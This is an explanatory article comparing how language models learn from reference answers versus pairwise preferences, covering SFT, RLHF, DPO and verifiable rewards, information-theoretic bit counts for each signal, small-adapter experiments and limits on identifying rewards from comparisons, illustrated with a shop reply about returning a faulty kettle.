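# What information is lost when reference answers are replaced by pairwise preferences

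## How does a model learn from a reference answer, and how from a comparison?

Developers build a large language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but it doesn't yet reliably answer questions. In the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and may continue with more questions about other capitals. During post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by adjusting it to fit answers, or judgements of answers, supplied by people and increasingly by other models.

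This supervision commonly takes one of two forms. A *reference answer* is an answer that someone writes or chooses as a target for a prompt. A *comparison*, or pairwise preference, is a pair of candidate answers to one prompt with a *verdict*, the label that marks one of them as better. Many well-known systems have used both, but training uses different mathematics for each, and replacing reference answers with comparisons changes what the model can learn about the answer someone had in mind.

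### The policy and the faulty kettle

Both forms of training act on a *policy*. The word comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. For a language model, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, define a policy as a map from the text so far to a probability distribution over the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Sampling token after token produces a whole answer, whose probability is the product of the steps:

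$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ the prompt, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The policy distributes probability over all possible answers to a prompt, and training shifts that probability among them.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how to return a faulty kettle. The reply might mention the 30-day limit on returns, ask for the receipt, give the return address, offer a free postage label, or end with a sales pitch for another kettle. The shop wants each of these five features either present or absent. Each choice is a *specification detail*, a particular requirement that a good answer should meet, which can be to leave something out. The full set of choices is the target. With two options for each feature, there are 32 possible targets, and the model starts with no information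 about which one is the shop's. This example is simpler than any real training set, because real answers have many more than five details and the model isn't given a list of them.

In this setting, a reference answer is a reply that an employee writes to match the target on all five features. A comparison is a pair of draft replies, marked to show which one matches the target on more of those features.

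### Training on reference answers

The most direct use of a reference answer is imitation. An answer that serves this purpose is a *demonstration*, and the training is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of each token of the demonstration given the prompt and the tokens before it. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

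$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts $x$ and demonstrations $y$ in the dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$. Because $\pi(y\mid x)$ is a product, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The lower the probability the policy assigns to a token, the more that token adds to the loss. Developers often compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that the prompt still passes through the model as context, so the model still learns how the reply depends on the request without being directly trained to reproduce the request.

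If the employee's reply gives the return address, SFT makes the tokens of that address more probable at the point where they occur. SFT also makes a sales pitch less probable when the reply leaves it out, even though no tokens mark the omission. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so when the reply stops after the address, raising the probability of stopping there leaves less for every other continuation, including the pitch.

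A reference answer can also be used for grading. The model writes its own answer, and a program or a person scores it against the reference. In the standard example, an arithmetic problem, the program checks only the final number, so the model may reach it by any route and in any wording. Imitation trains the model on the order, length and phrasing of the reference as well as its content, whereas grading trains it only on what the check examines. If a program checked the kettle reply only for the correct return address, the score would not train the model on the other four features.

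### Training on comparisons

To produce a comparison, a developer typically samples two answers to a prompt from the model after SFT and asks a person which is better. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other. The person contributes only one binary label, since the model wrote both answers.

Labelers sometimes use a finer scale. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an early Anthropic project that collected preferences in eight grades, from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other, then reduced them to a binary signal for training. That step keeps the *ordinal* information, the order of the two answers, and discards the *cardinal* information, the size of the gap between them. Lambert also stresses that the winner only has to be better than the other answer, so both may be wrong. The winning kettle draft may still contain the unwanted sales pitch. Because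 the label is only relative, it also matters which answers the labeler sees. Developers prefer *on-policy* comparisons, which use answers from the current model or a close relative, because models differ in how they write.

A list of winners and losers is not yet something that a model can maximise. The usual bridge is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical assumption from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, or reward, and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it as

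$$\Pr(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as an answer to the prompt $x$, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' rewards. The reward $r^*$ is an unobserved number, and the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. If they differ by one point, the answer with the higher reward has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by three points, about 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' Elo points to predict how often one beats the other. The assumption is convenient, but Swamy and colleagues concede that it is not reasonable for preferences pooled from many different raters. They still adopt it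 for most of their analysis, as does much of the field.

The next step is to fit a *reward model*, which gives any single answer a numerical score. Developers often take the SFT model and replace its last layer, the one that predicts tokens, with a layer that outputs one number. They then minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big],\qquad \Delta_\phi=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

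Here $\Delta_\phi$ is the gap between the winner's score and the loser's, $r_\phi$ the reward model, $\phi$ its adjustable parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset of comparisons. The loss shrinks as the model scores winners further above losers. In statistical terms this is ordinary classification with two classes.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for years the standard choice was proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective contains a brake:

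$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of this stage, normally the SFT model. (The subscript stands for "reference policy" and is unrelated to reference answers.) The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the two distributions have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the scores are unreliable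 elsewhere. The whole sequence, from SFT through the reward model to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the penalised problem above. For any reward $r$, the best policy is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

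$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$ and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model uses nothing except differences. Substitution into the reward-model loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

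$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w-g_l)\big)\big],\qquad g_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

The quantity $g_w$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the winner has become since the start of training, and $g_l$ does the same for the loser. The loss depends only on the gap between them and falls as the winner gains on the loser. The update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, most strongly on pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. However, the loss can also fall while the winner becomes less probable, provided the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. The SFT loss depends on the demonstration's own probability, so it can fall only if that probability rises. A DPO update also acts on the whole winning draft about the kettle and the whole losing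 one, without isolating the feature that decided the verdict.

*Preference fine-tuning* covers both routes, the one through a reward model and the direct one.

### Right or wrong, better or worse

When a program can check the answer, a model can also be trained without preferences, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* page describes the training procedure as very similar to RLHF, except that a scoring function replaces the reward model and returns a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A textbook chapter published by Manning lists answer matching and unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and inspect the result) as typical checks. Answer matching uses the reference answer as a grading key during training.

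A check of this kind judges one answer at a time against a fixed standard. Two wrong answers both score 0, but a labeler comparing them could still prefer the clearer or less harmful one. A preference for one answer over another, however, doesn't show whether either is right. Checks also require answers that can be verified, which is usually possible for a proof or a program but not for a tactful reply to an annoyed customer. The two approaches can overlap, since a developer can use an answer key to create comparisons by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. The RLHF Book counts SFT, preference fine-tuning and verifiable rewards as the three optimisation methods of current post-training.

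### How comparisons came to supplement written answers

Research on learning from human ratings and rankings is older than modern language models, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it to deep neural networks. The researchers asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, then fitted a reward function to the judgments with the Bradley-Terry formula. In the robot tasks, training on about 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. In the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave more mixed results. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. The researchers chose comparisons for three main reasons: people can recognise behaviour they could not demonstrate, such as the right movement for a machine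 with many joints and a very inhuman shape; the judges need no expertise; and they find it easier to compare consistently than to give consistent numerical scores. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, proposed that such techniques could "complement and extend" imitation learning.

Language models followed two years later, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had people pick the best of four continuations or summaries, using about 5,000 such choices for style and 60,000 for summarisation. The recipe became standard with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 12,725 training prompts with demonstrations and 33,207 with rankings. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to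 each prompt in the second set, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. The demonstration figure is larger than the number of distinct instructions, because the team built several training examples from some instructions by recombining their sample cases. The team first ran SFT on the demonstrations, then used the comparisons to improve a model that could already follow instructions.

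Stiennon and colleagues argued for comparisons partly because the SFT loss does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from an unimportant one, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also trains the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to use comparisons for tasks that had too few written examples, or none. Neither argument shows that comparisons are an efficient way to convey what people want. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal", and suggested that labelers might instead edit the model's answers or write critiques of them.

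## How many bits does each signal carry?

The InstructGPT team doubted that comparisons were the most efficient way to convey what people want. To check this, we need a unit that can measure the information in both a written answer and a verdict. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides the bit. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. In the kettle example there are 32 possible targets, and five such questions can identify one, because $2^5=32$. A model with no information about the shop's wishes therefore needs five bits to identify the target.

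### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* extends this count to outcomes that aren't equally likely. For an unknown $X$ whose possible values $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$, it is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The term $-\log_2 p(x)$ is the surprise of a single outcome. An outcome with a probability of one half has one bit of surprise, one with a probability of a quarter has two bits, and one with a probability of one in a million has almost 20. Entropy is the average surprise. It is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

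*Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

Here $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after seeing $Y$. Entropy and mutual information can differ greatly. If a labeler decides by tossing a coin, each verdict has one bit of entropy because both outcomes are equally likely, but the mutual information between the verdicts and the shop's wishes is zero.

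### The bits in a verdict

A verdict has two possible values, so it reveals at most one bit on average. It reaches that maximum only when the learner considers both outcomes equally likely and the labeler makes no mistakes. If the learner can already predict an error-free verdict with 95% confidence, the verdict reveals only 0.29 bits on average.

Mistakes are expensive. Suppose the labeler picks the wrong answer at random with probability $e$. A verdict on two evenly matched candidates then carries

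$$I=1-h(e),\qquad h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

With $e=0.25$, $h(e)$ is 0.81 and the verdict carries about 0.19 bits. An error rate of one in four removes four-fifths of the information because the learner can't tell which verdicts are wrong. At a 10% error rate, the verdict carries 0.53 bits.

Ranking several answers yields more bits per prompt than comparing two. There are $K!$ ways to order $K$ answers, so a ranking without ties carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. That is 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 for nine, the smallest and largest sets that the InstructGPT labelers ranked. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but the pairs carry fewer than 36 bits because many of the verdicts follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. The project had 33,207 training prompts with rankings, which could hold at most about 150,000 bits if every prompt had four answers and 610,000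 if every prompt had nine.

### The bits in a reference answer

A written answer doesn't come from a short list of options, so measuring it requires a set of probabilities for all the answers that someone might have written. The policy provides one. The *description length* of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$L(y\mid x)=-\log_2\pi(y\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, explain this quantity as the number of bits that a compression program using the model's predictions needs to store the text. It is also the SFT loss on a single demonstration, apart from the base of the logarithm.

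The loss on datasets that developers use is often around one bit per token, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. At that rate, a 200-token reply has a description length of 200 bits, and the probability that the policy would have written exactly that reply is $2^{-200}$, or less than one in $10^{60}$. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a higher typical figure of about 3 bits per token once pretraining is well under way, which would make the same reply 600 bits. It gives a maximum of about 16 bits per token, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000.

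Some tokens carry far more bits than others. If the policy gives 150 of the 200 tokens a probability of 95% each and the other 50 a probability of one in sixteen each, the 150 contribute about 11 bits in total and the 50 contribute 200.

Most of this total has little to do with what the shop wants. Let $s$ stand for the five kettle features as they appear in the reply: which are present and which are absent. Since the reply fixes $s$, its description length splits exactly into two parts:

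$$-\log_2\pi(y\mid x)=-\log_2\pi(s\mid x)\;-\;\log_2\pi(y\mid s,x)$$

If the policy produces all 32 combinations equally often, the combination accounts for 5 bits. The remaining 195 bits specify which of the many suitable replies the employee wrote, for instance whether it opens with an apology or with thanks, and whether it tells the customer to "send" the kettle back or "return" it. If the shop cares about tone, then tone belongs on the list of features, and a few of the 195 bits would count toward the combination instead.

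Description length also doesn't depend on how good the answer is. Tan and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 options. Each sequence holds 704 bits, more than three times as many as the kettle reply, but would be useless to a customer. Thinking Machines Lab accordingly treats a dataset's description length as an upper bound on the capacity a model needs. A model would need that much to memorise every answer, but less to do well on new prompts.

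### The kettle in bits

The gap is much smaller for the five features themselves. One correct reference answer reveals all 5 bits, provided the model can recognise the features in the text. Learning the same 5 bits from comparisons takes at least five noise-free verdicts. The shop can reach that minimum with five pairs of drafts, each pair differing in a single feature, such as a reply with the free postage label and the same reply without it.

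If the labeler errs a quarter of the time, the minimum is 5 divided by 0.19, or roughly 27 verdicts. Simple methods need more. Repeating each of the five comparisons 19 times and using the majority verdict takes 95 verdicts and gives the shop about a 96% chance of getting all five features right.

On the matters the shop cares about, the reference carries as much information as 5 to 27 of the best possible comparisons, while its full description length suggests a ratio of 200 to 1 or more. The lower estimate somewhat understates the reference's advantage because it counts whether the reply gives a return address, but not which address. Street names and postcodes can add dozens of bits that a model can't guess, and the employee's reply contains them all.

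### The verdict and the two texts

A comparison also contains two texts, and each has a description length of its own. Whether they hold any information about the target depends on who wrote them. Let $T$ be the target, $y_1$ and $y_2$ the two answers and $v$ the verdict. For a given prompt, mutual information adds up as follows:

$$I(T;\,y_1,y_2,v)=I(T;\,y_1,y_2)+I(T;\,v\mid y_1,y_2)$$

The second term is the verdict's contribution and can't exceed one bit. The first term is zero if the current policy wrote both answers, since it could have produced the same texts without any information from the shop. If an employee wrote one of them, the first term can be as large as the information in a reference answer. A text from a stronger model can also contribute this much, limited by what that model knows about the target. Training on such a pair raises the probability of the expert's text relative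 to the other one, which is how the model learns the return address, regardless of how much information the verdict carries.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, provide an extreme case. Their pairs need no judge at all: one policy generates every winner, another generates every loser, and the label simply records which is which. In their synthetic experiment the policies were distributions over a fixed set of options instead of over texts. The winners came from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the losers from a policy built for the purpose. DPO on these pairs converged on the target policy $\pi^*$. The proof requires the losers to follow the distribution

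$$\pi_l(y)=\frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

where $C$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. An answer is thus more common among the losers the less the target favours it. The formula contains $\pi^*$, so whoever builds the losing policy must already have the target. The information enters through the choice of texts, without any person expressing a preference.

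A dataset of comparisons can therefore hold far more than one bit per pair. Good results from DPO on expert-written winners aren't evidence of what a model can learn from verdicts alone. The one-bit limit applies when the model writes both candidates, as in the usual RLHF procedure.

### One bit per episode

A similar count appears in a debate about reinforcement learning, mostly in the setting where a program checks answers. The argument is that if the program returns only right or wrong at the end of an *episode* (one complete attempt at a task), the model learns at most one bit from the attempt, even if it contains thousands of tokens. SFT on a text of the same length provides information at every token.

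Thinking Machines Lab derived the limit for policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. These methods compute an update $G=S\cdot A$. The factor $S=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction in the model's parameters that would make the attempt $\tau$ more probable. The factor $A$, the advantage, is a number that expresses how much better or worse than expected the attempt scored. The model's own attempt determines $S$ completely, so $S$ reveals nothing about the unknown reward function $R$. Only $A$ depends on $R$, and it follows that

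$$I(G;\,R\mid\text{history})\le H(A)$$

where the history covers the current policy and everything that happened earlier in training. If the advantage can take only two values, $H(A)$ is at most one bit. The limit is highest when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% the result of an attempt carries 0.08 bits on average, and if the model never succeeds it carries none.

The company used this to predict how little capacity reinforcement learning needs. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on, or adapter, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each yields at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 has 3 million parameters, and earlier research had found that neural networks can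 store about two bits in each. The adapter should therefore have more than enough capacity, and in the company's experiments rank 1 did match training the whole model. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) later reported consistent results from a sweep of ranks, in which an adapter for Qwen3 8B scored 79.3% on a set of hard mathematics problems at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64. Training collapsed at rank 128, but because of instability rather than a lack of capacity. These results fit the one-bit estimate but don't confirm it, because an adapter that can hold 6 million bits would also have been large enough if each attempt had delivered ten bits.

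The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that, for frontier systems with reasoning chains of more than 10,000 tokens, a right-or-wrong reward supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. On software tasks that take a million tokens, the figure falls below a millionth of a bit per token, compared with about 3 bits per token in pretraining. The Initiative cautions that these are limits on the information available, not measurements of what the model learns, and that partial credit could raise them. It also notes that the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is much less useful to a user than knowing whether an attempt succeeded.

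The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) collects two objections from researchers. Rishabh Agarwal argued that a success on a problem the model solves once in a million attempts should change the model more than a success on one it solves once in ten. That is correct, but it is consistent with the limit, because the rare success has a surprise of about 20 bits but occurs so seldom that the average per attempt is close to zero. Susan Zhang objected that a reward for each step or token would let the information grow with the length of the attempt, so the limit applies to single end-of-answer rewards and not to reinforcement learning in general. Thinking Machines Lab concedes the same point.

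The same limit applies to comparisons when the policy writes both answers, and it is slightly tighter because the one bit now covers two attempts. A reward model can't get around the limit, even though it can score millions of fresh answers with finely graded numbers. Under the *data processing inequality*, a general theorem, calculations on a dataset can't add information about the source of the data. If a shop collects 1,000 verdicts on the policy's own drafts, fits a reward model and runs 100,000 episodes against it, those episodes can convey at most 1,000 bits about what the shop wants. A program that checks answers isn't limited in this way, because every new attempt produces a new result.

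In reinforcement learning on long tasks, generating the attempt uses most of the compute. The point about compute applies less well to human comparisons of ordinary replies, where the scarce resource is usually the labeler's time.

### Learning to reason in 13 parameters

How well a model learns from a training signal doesn't depend only on how much information the signal carries. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that when they made the trainable part of a model extremely small, reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards beat SFT on good solutions, even though the solutions carry far more information.

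They devised TinyLoRA, a variant of LoRA that breaks each weight matrix into its most important directions, defines a few fixed random ways of adjusting them, and trains only the strength of each adjustment. Layers can share these strengths, so TinyLoRA can train as few as one parameter. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of 7,500 school-level word problems. One set of runs used SFT on worked solutions. The other used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several attempts at a problem and scores each against the group's average, with a reward for an exactly matching final answer. They tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and averaged over three random seeds.

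| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained model) | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The adapter's 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Three passes through the problems, with four attempts at each, produced 90,000 rewards carrying at most one bit each, and the adapter could retain at most 208 of those bits. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.

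Morris and colleagues explain the gap by separating signal from noise. For $k$ attempts at a prompt, the useful information lies entirely in the rewards and amounts to at most $k$ bits. The rest is random variation, which is easy to discard because features that lead to correct answers consistently occur with high reward, while irrelevant features cancel out over many samples. A demonstration has no reward to separate the two. SFT treats every token as equally worth learning, so the model uses capacity on the 195 bits of wording as well as the 5 bits of substance. This waste may not matter with billions of trainable parameters, but it does with 13.

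This account simplifies the experiment, which changed the source of the texts along with the number of bits. SFT used worked solutions from another source, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts. The researchers acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. The results also depended on the model. Llama 3 models barely improved with fewer than five parameters and needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same performance. All the tasks were mathematical.

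The baseline is another reason for doubt. For a second series of experiments, which used harder training problems and a different prompt format, the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from an earlier study, and the 13-parameter version at 91.8%. Much of the 15-point gain in the main experiment may therefore reflect a better fit to the test's format. Morris and colleagues themselves suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. However, the gain wasn't confined to easy problems. In the second series, the average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%.

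### Can a few relevant bits be enough?

A signal's usefulness depends on what its bits are about as well as how many there are. Next-token prediction supplies plenty of information, but most of it is about things nobody needs, whereas a reward supplies very little, all of it about success at the task. A few bits of reward can therefore be enough if the model is already close to the desired behaviour. In 2017, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 human comparisons, or about 110 bytes of verdicts, although it also learned a great deal about its own body from the simulator.

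Tan and colleagues directly tested one implication by measuring how many bits a model stores. They trained identical small adapters on three-digit addition, with SFT and with GRPO, until both had improved from 77% accuracy to about 94%. They then measured how much better each adapter compressed its 2,000 training answers than comparable unseen ones, and subtracted the same gap for adapters trained on different sums. SFT had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and GRPO about 57. As the reply would predict, the extra 136 bits did not improve accuracy.

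There is also evidence that a task can require far fewer rewards than policy gradients use. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) kept the TinyLoRA adapter but replaced the training algorithm. Its method tries a setting of the adapter's few parameters, counts how many problems the model then solves, and uses a statistical model of the results to pick the next setting. On models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it overtook GRPO's final accuracy after 2,000 attempts on average, whereas GRPO used 101,000. Each attempt is marked right or wrong, so 2,000 attempts provide at most 2,000 bits. Both accuracies are for models that always choose the most probable token, a measure the new method could optimise directly and GRPO could not.

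Random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct, have improved one model substantially, though they should achieve nothing if relevant bits drive the improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

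Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced the effect to test questions that had leaked into pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. This supports the view that the reward's information matters when the model can't rely on memorised answers.

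Leakage doesn't explain all the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained gains on synthetic problems too. They took two versions of an OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more task-focused data. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the later version had generated the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Neither received any information about which answers were correct, so the difference must come from what each model could already do.

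A rise in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how many bits a training signal delivered. This weakens the argument based on the 13-parameter experiment, which used the model family in which Wu and colleagues found the leaked questions. Repeating the experiment with random rewards would show how much of the 15-point gain depended on the information in the reward.

Training benefits from a high share of relevant bits, and from more of them if possible. In *on-policy distillation*, the model writes its own attempts and a stronger model grades every token, so the model gets a dense signal on its own texts. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites results from the Qwen team in which this method reached 74.4% on a competition mathematics test after 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 hours. The two signals differ in more than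 density, because the stronger model contributes knowledge that a right-or-wrong check lacks, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fewer bits are better. Human verdicts can have a low share of relevant bits. When a labeler errs a quarter of the time, most of each verdict's entropy is noise.

The reply fails where the missing information is arbitrary. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the training data, such as a two-digit code or an eight-digit number belonging to a fictitious user. When a secret appeared four times, the model retained 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in a two-digit code and 18.9 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number after SFT, but none of either after GRPO. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times, the model made 1,536 guesses during GRPO, and at most ten were right. It never guessed an eight-digit number correctly, so there was nothing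 to reward.

The shop's return address is a secret of this kind. The model could soon learn to include an address through verdicts on its own drafts, but no verdict could favour the correct address until the model wrote it by chance.

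## What can no number of comparisons reveal?

With enough drafts, the model would eventually write the shop's return address by chance, and a verdict could then favour that draft. Other kinds of information would still be missing even if the shop collected error-free verdicts on every possible pair of replies. A quantity is *identifiable* from a type of data if unlimited amounts of that data would determine it uniquely. Comparisons leave several important facts about a reward unidentifiable.

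### Rewards that the data can't separate

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a general framework for this problem. It treats a data source as a function $f$ that takes the true reward and returns everything that unlimited data would show. For comparisons, $f(R)$ is the complete list of verdicts under the reward $R$ or, if labelers make mistakes, the probability of each verdict. Rewards with the same $f(R)$ form a group, and no amount of data from that source can distinguish between its members.

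Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Let $g(R)$ be whatever the developer wants to work out from the reward, such as the best policy. The data source is sufficient for that purpose if, for every pair of rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

A dataset is sufficient for a purpose only if all the rewards in a group lead to the same result. The same dataset can therefore be sufficient for one purpose and not for another. If the rewards lead to different results, a better algorithm doesn't help, because its input is identical for every reward in the group.

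### Two good replies or two bad ones

Suppose the shop scores replies on a scale where zero marks the worst reply it is willing to send. Two drafts about the faulty kettle might have rewards of 2 and 1, or of −8 and −9. The difference is one point in both cases, so under the Bradley-Terry model a labeler picks the better draft 73% of the time either way.

Training also produces the same policy. If $c$ is a constant added to the reward of every answer to the prompt, the best policy under the penalised objective becomes

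$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+c)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+c)/\beta}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The factor $e^{c/\beta}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts and conclude that any reward in the group will do for finding the policy. But the shop may also want to know whether to send the better draft or pass the customer to an employee. It should send a draft with a reward of 2 and hold back one with a reward of −8, but it cannot learn which reward the better draft has from any number of comparisons between drafts.

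The unknown constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that comparisons fix scores up to a single constant only among items connected by a chain of comparisons. Labelers only compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain connects a reply about a kettle to a reply about chest pain. A reward model still scores both replies on one scale, but the offset between the two prompts' scores depends on how the network happens to generalise.

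A fixed point of reference solves the problem. The shop could include "pass the customer to an employee" among the candidates, so that comparing a draft with it shows whether the draft is better than sending none. It could also ask labelers whether a single reply meets a stated standard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes the second approach in a model where each answer has an average reward $r$ and its own spread $s$, with Gaussian noise. In this model, pairwise data determine neither the constant that can be added to every reward nor the unit of measurement, since doubling every $r$ and every $s$ changes no choice probability. Two thresholds are enough to fix both, because the shares of judgments that place an answer above each threshold give two equations for its $r$ and $s$.

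An employee who writes a reference answer has normally judged it fit to send, even though the answer has no score either. A comparison only shows that the winning draft was preferred to another, so both may be unfit to send.

### What four kinds of data would fix

Skalse and colleagues study tasks with several steps, each with its own reward. For a language model, the situation at each step is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The return of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. For these tasks, Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited data from different sources would determine about the rewards.

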